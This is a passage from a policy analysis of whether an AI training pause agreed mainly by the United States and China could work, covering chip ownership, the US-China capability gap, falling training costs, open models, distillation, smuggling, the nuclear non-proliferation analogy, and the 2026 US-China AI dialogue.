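Concentrating on a few compute-rich states would greatly reduce the diplomacy required. Two governments have one bilateral relationship to settle, ten have 45, and the 193 members of the UN have 18,528. Big conferences simplify this by negotiating in blocs, but any government whose consent is essential can still hold out for a concession.

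### Where the chips and the models are

Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go. About 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China, and the remaining 18% to all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which also counts the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on less powerful ones.

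Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the US government could regulate most of it through five companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Adding those to the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China gives about 9% of their world total, close to the share in the customs data.

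The largest sites are mostly American too. By July 2026, companies were running or building more than 60 very large AI data centres, only three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the 60 or so sites account for only about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity, so inspectors who visited only those sites would miss nearly three-quarters of it.

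Model development is even more concentrated than chips. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index lists 50 models from American developers and 30 from Chinese developers, according to Caixin Global (2026).

On these figures, a treaty that bound only the United States would cover most of the chips, and adding China would cover relatively few more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That share may fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The reason to include China is that its developers are the closest behind those in the United States.

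### How much time a pause would gain

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated about six months for a pause by the United States alone and a couple of years for a pause by the United States and China.

The six-month estimate has been fairly accurate. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

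Other comparisons show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, Business Today (2026) reported. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the lead at around 3% in October. Stanford's report also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. A lead of a few percent can still represent months of work, especially on tests where the best models already score near the maximum.

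The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even the gap in months depends on how it is calculated. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 150 in January and one that scores 158 in July, and a Chinese company releases a model that scores 154 in September. The Chinese company is eight months behind when compared with the weaker American model and two months behind when compared with the stronger one. If American progress was steady between the two releases, it reached 154 in April, which makes the gap five months.

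The gap between leaders and followers during a race may also understate how much time a pause would gain. Followers can copy methods that leaders have already tested, but if the leaders paused, followers would have to find new methods themselves, and Chinese developers would have far less computing capacity for this. China might therefore take six months to catch up with a paused United States and considerably longer to move well ahead.

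The couple-of-years estimate for a two-state pause is harder to update, because most published comparisons are between the United States and China. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the estimate look optimistic. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. A French or Emirati developer could start from one of these models instead of spending two years reaching that level.

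A developer that reaches the frontier late would still have to improve on its model without American or Chinese developers to follow. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. If it takes ten years, the late developer would still have most of the work left to do.

### Whether other states would follow

Scher and colleagues intend the two-state deal to expand. They think a coalition including the United States and China could attract nearly all other states because of the two countries' influence and lead in AI. They expect governments to sign once they understand the risks and conclude that nobody can avoid them alone. They also believe that if some developers stayed outside, a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress those projects enough to remove the threat.

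The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) partly supports concentrating on a few compute-rich states. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, and most of the world eventually joined. But France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. A couple of years is very little time for an AI treaty to do better, especially when one holdout with a large data centre could undo the agreement.

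The United States and China would also need other countries' help to put pressure on holdouts. Taiwan and the Netherlands, for example, have no frontier developer but control essential parts of the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply, so China could do less than the United States to cut off other countries' chips.

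The American lead might also stop the coalition from forming. An agreement between two states is easy to negotiate only if both want it. The United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, and its government may prefer to keep that advantage. This would be consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found no clear case of a major power giving up a decisive technology.

### The falling cost of a dangerous model

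An agreement among compute-rich states covers most of the risk only while dangerous training requires a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. They take this rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute requirement for language models halved about every eight months.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a dangerous capability, and the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of three each year. The compute needed would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3).

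The table below shows what this would mean for a new developer. It uses the chip speed assumed earlier and MIRI's estimate that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and holds both constant.

| Years after the first model | Compute for the same capability | Cost of the run | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | 11,600 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $33 million | 3,900 |
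| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $11 million | 1,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.7 million | 430 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.2 million | 140 |

In the first year, few countries would have the chips or the expertise. By the fourth year, a developer could buy 140 chips for about $4.4 million at 2025 prices, which most governments, many universities and some criminal groups could afford. By then, a treaty among a few states would leave out many of the places where the training run could happen. Better chips would make this happen sooner.

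If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a rate well within the range of published estimates, it would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in only two years. These estimates vary widely, partly because the compute needed has fallen much faster for some tasks than for others.

One recent example is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that it matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes the result to more careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The Allen Institute trained it on nearly six trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate. That is roughly the MIRI draft's cap and a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Matching a model on several benchmarks is easier than matching all its abilities, but a regulator could not assume that small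 training runs produce only weak models.

Efficiency gains might slow under a treaty, because researchers find many of them by running experiments on large clusters, and most of the biggest clusters are in the United States. If frontier companies there and in China stopped that work, efficiency elsewhere would probably improve less than threefold a year. The MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to slow these gains, but a version that bound only the two states could not stop a laboratory in London or Abu Dhabi from continuing the research.

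### Open models and distillation

Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not need to repeat its training. Chinese developers release many of the best ones, and a Mozilla report put these four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cut off much of the supply by stopping companies in both countries from releasing better models, but it could not recall the copies already on computers in other countries.

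Distillation can also spread capability with far less compute than the original training. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller open models on them, including one with 32 billion parameters. Even if the examples had averaged 10,000 tokens each, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once would have taken about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixth of the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval.

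A distilled model normally learns only what the stronger model can already do, so distillation helps followers catch up with the leader much more than it helps them overtake it. If the two leading states stopped development before anyone had trained a dangerous model, nobody would have one to distil. If they stopped afterwards, a small group could copy part of the model's abilities from its answers alone, unless the owner restricted access. This is a good reason to reach a two-state agreement early, even though other states would have to join later.

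### New places to train

The same few countries will probably continue to own most AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will own about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2031, Europe about 5%, and all other countries except the United States about 11%. That would leave the United States with just under 70%.

But even a small share of the world's AI computing capacity is a lot of chips. Stanford HAI puts that capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If 18% of it is outside the United States and China, other countries have the equivalent of about three million H100s.

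Europe 2031 mentions plans for data centres of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, a 300-megawatt site would hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Used together on one model, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. One such site outside the agreement would be enough to defeat it, whatever share of the world's chips its members held.

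Many foreign sites belong to American companies or rent capacity to them, so Washington could impose conditions on the owners, but its control would be incomplete. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where AI companies have their headquarters and countries where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. The report cautions that neither headquarters nor production by itself gives a government control. A two-state treaty would therefore need the cooperation of host governments, even where the chips have American owners.

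Without that cooperation, chips can be smuggled through other countries, as trade between Malaysia and China suggests. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a sign that about $3 billion of chips may have reached China illegally.

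### Nuclear controls and a general-purpose technology

Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons by concentrating on a few suppliers. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that this approach does not suit AI.

AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas companies and governments can apply AI in almost any sector. Horowitz and Kahn also see no AI equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them, Chinese companies may learn to make comparable ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

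Horowitz and Kahn's third point is that AI gains military value gradually, as aircraft and engines did, whereas even an old, simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Nuclear inspectors therefore have a clear threshold to enforce. Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI rules on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

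*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that governments could control the specialised chips used to train the most advanced AI systems and leave most uses of AI alone. It accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology, but points out that training these systems takes tens of thousands of chips running for months in enormous data centres. As a precedent, CNAS notes that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons.

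The disagreement is partly about a treaty's purpose. Chip controls would do little against a government that uses existing models for surveillance or cyberattacks, because it could run open models on ordinary equipment. Chip controls could do much more to prevent a training run larger than any yet attempted. Horowitz and Kahn regard superintelligence as an ambiguous and unproven concept, but they concede that it might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

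Smuggling is a more serious problem for a low cap than a high one. One thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier, these chips would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but less than 18 days to perform 10²⁴. A control system that let even that few chips escape could enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP for now, but not the MIRI draft's cap.

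The smuggling record may also make chips look harder to control than they would be under a treaty. American officials were trying to keep chips from China while Chinese buyers wanted them. If China joined an agreement, its customs officers and police would also be looking for illegal chips. The buyers still excluded would be poorer, and fewer chips would probably leak to them.

The criticism is strongest over the longer term. After four years of threefold efficiency gains, suppliers could no longer prevent dangerous training by controlling only large orders. They would have to track purchases of about a hundred chips, and eventually chips that businesses everywhere use for harmless work. A chip-based agreement therefore gives governments time, but they would need other ways to control the risk before it runs out.

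### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that a recent round of trade negotiations between the two countries had been the first to include a dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

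On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

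Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

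These political commitments between governments go further than a company's promise to test its own models, but none legally binds either government to limit training, accept inspections or make its companies stop. The agreement on military decisions comes closest to a rule for governments themselves, but it concerns how they use AI, and they have announced no way to verify compliance.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes something between these talks and a permanent cap. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or a sudden rise in a developer's use of chips. If those signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, each side would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that verification would be imperfect and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous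 enough that both sides would rather comply.

An agreed pause would do more than the incident channel, which carries a warning only after something has gone wrong, but it would be harder to verify. Foreign governments have some chance of noticing a new data centre, but they would need access to a company's records or staff to learn how much research an AI system does there. The two governments would have to agree on that access before a pause would be much use.

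A communication channel can still be useful before any limit exists. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty with Britain that banned most nuclear tests. However, the three governments had been negotiating a test ban for nearly five years by then, whereas Washington and Beijing have not announced talks on a training limit.
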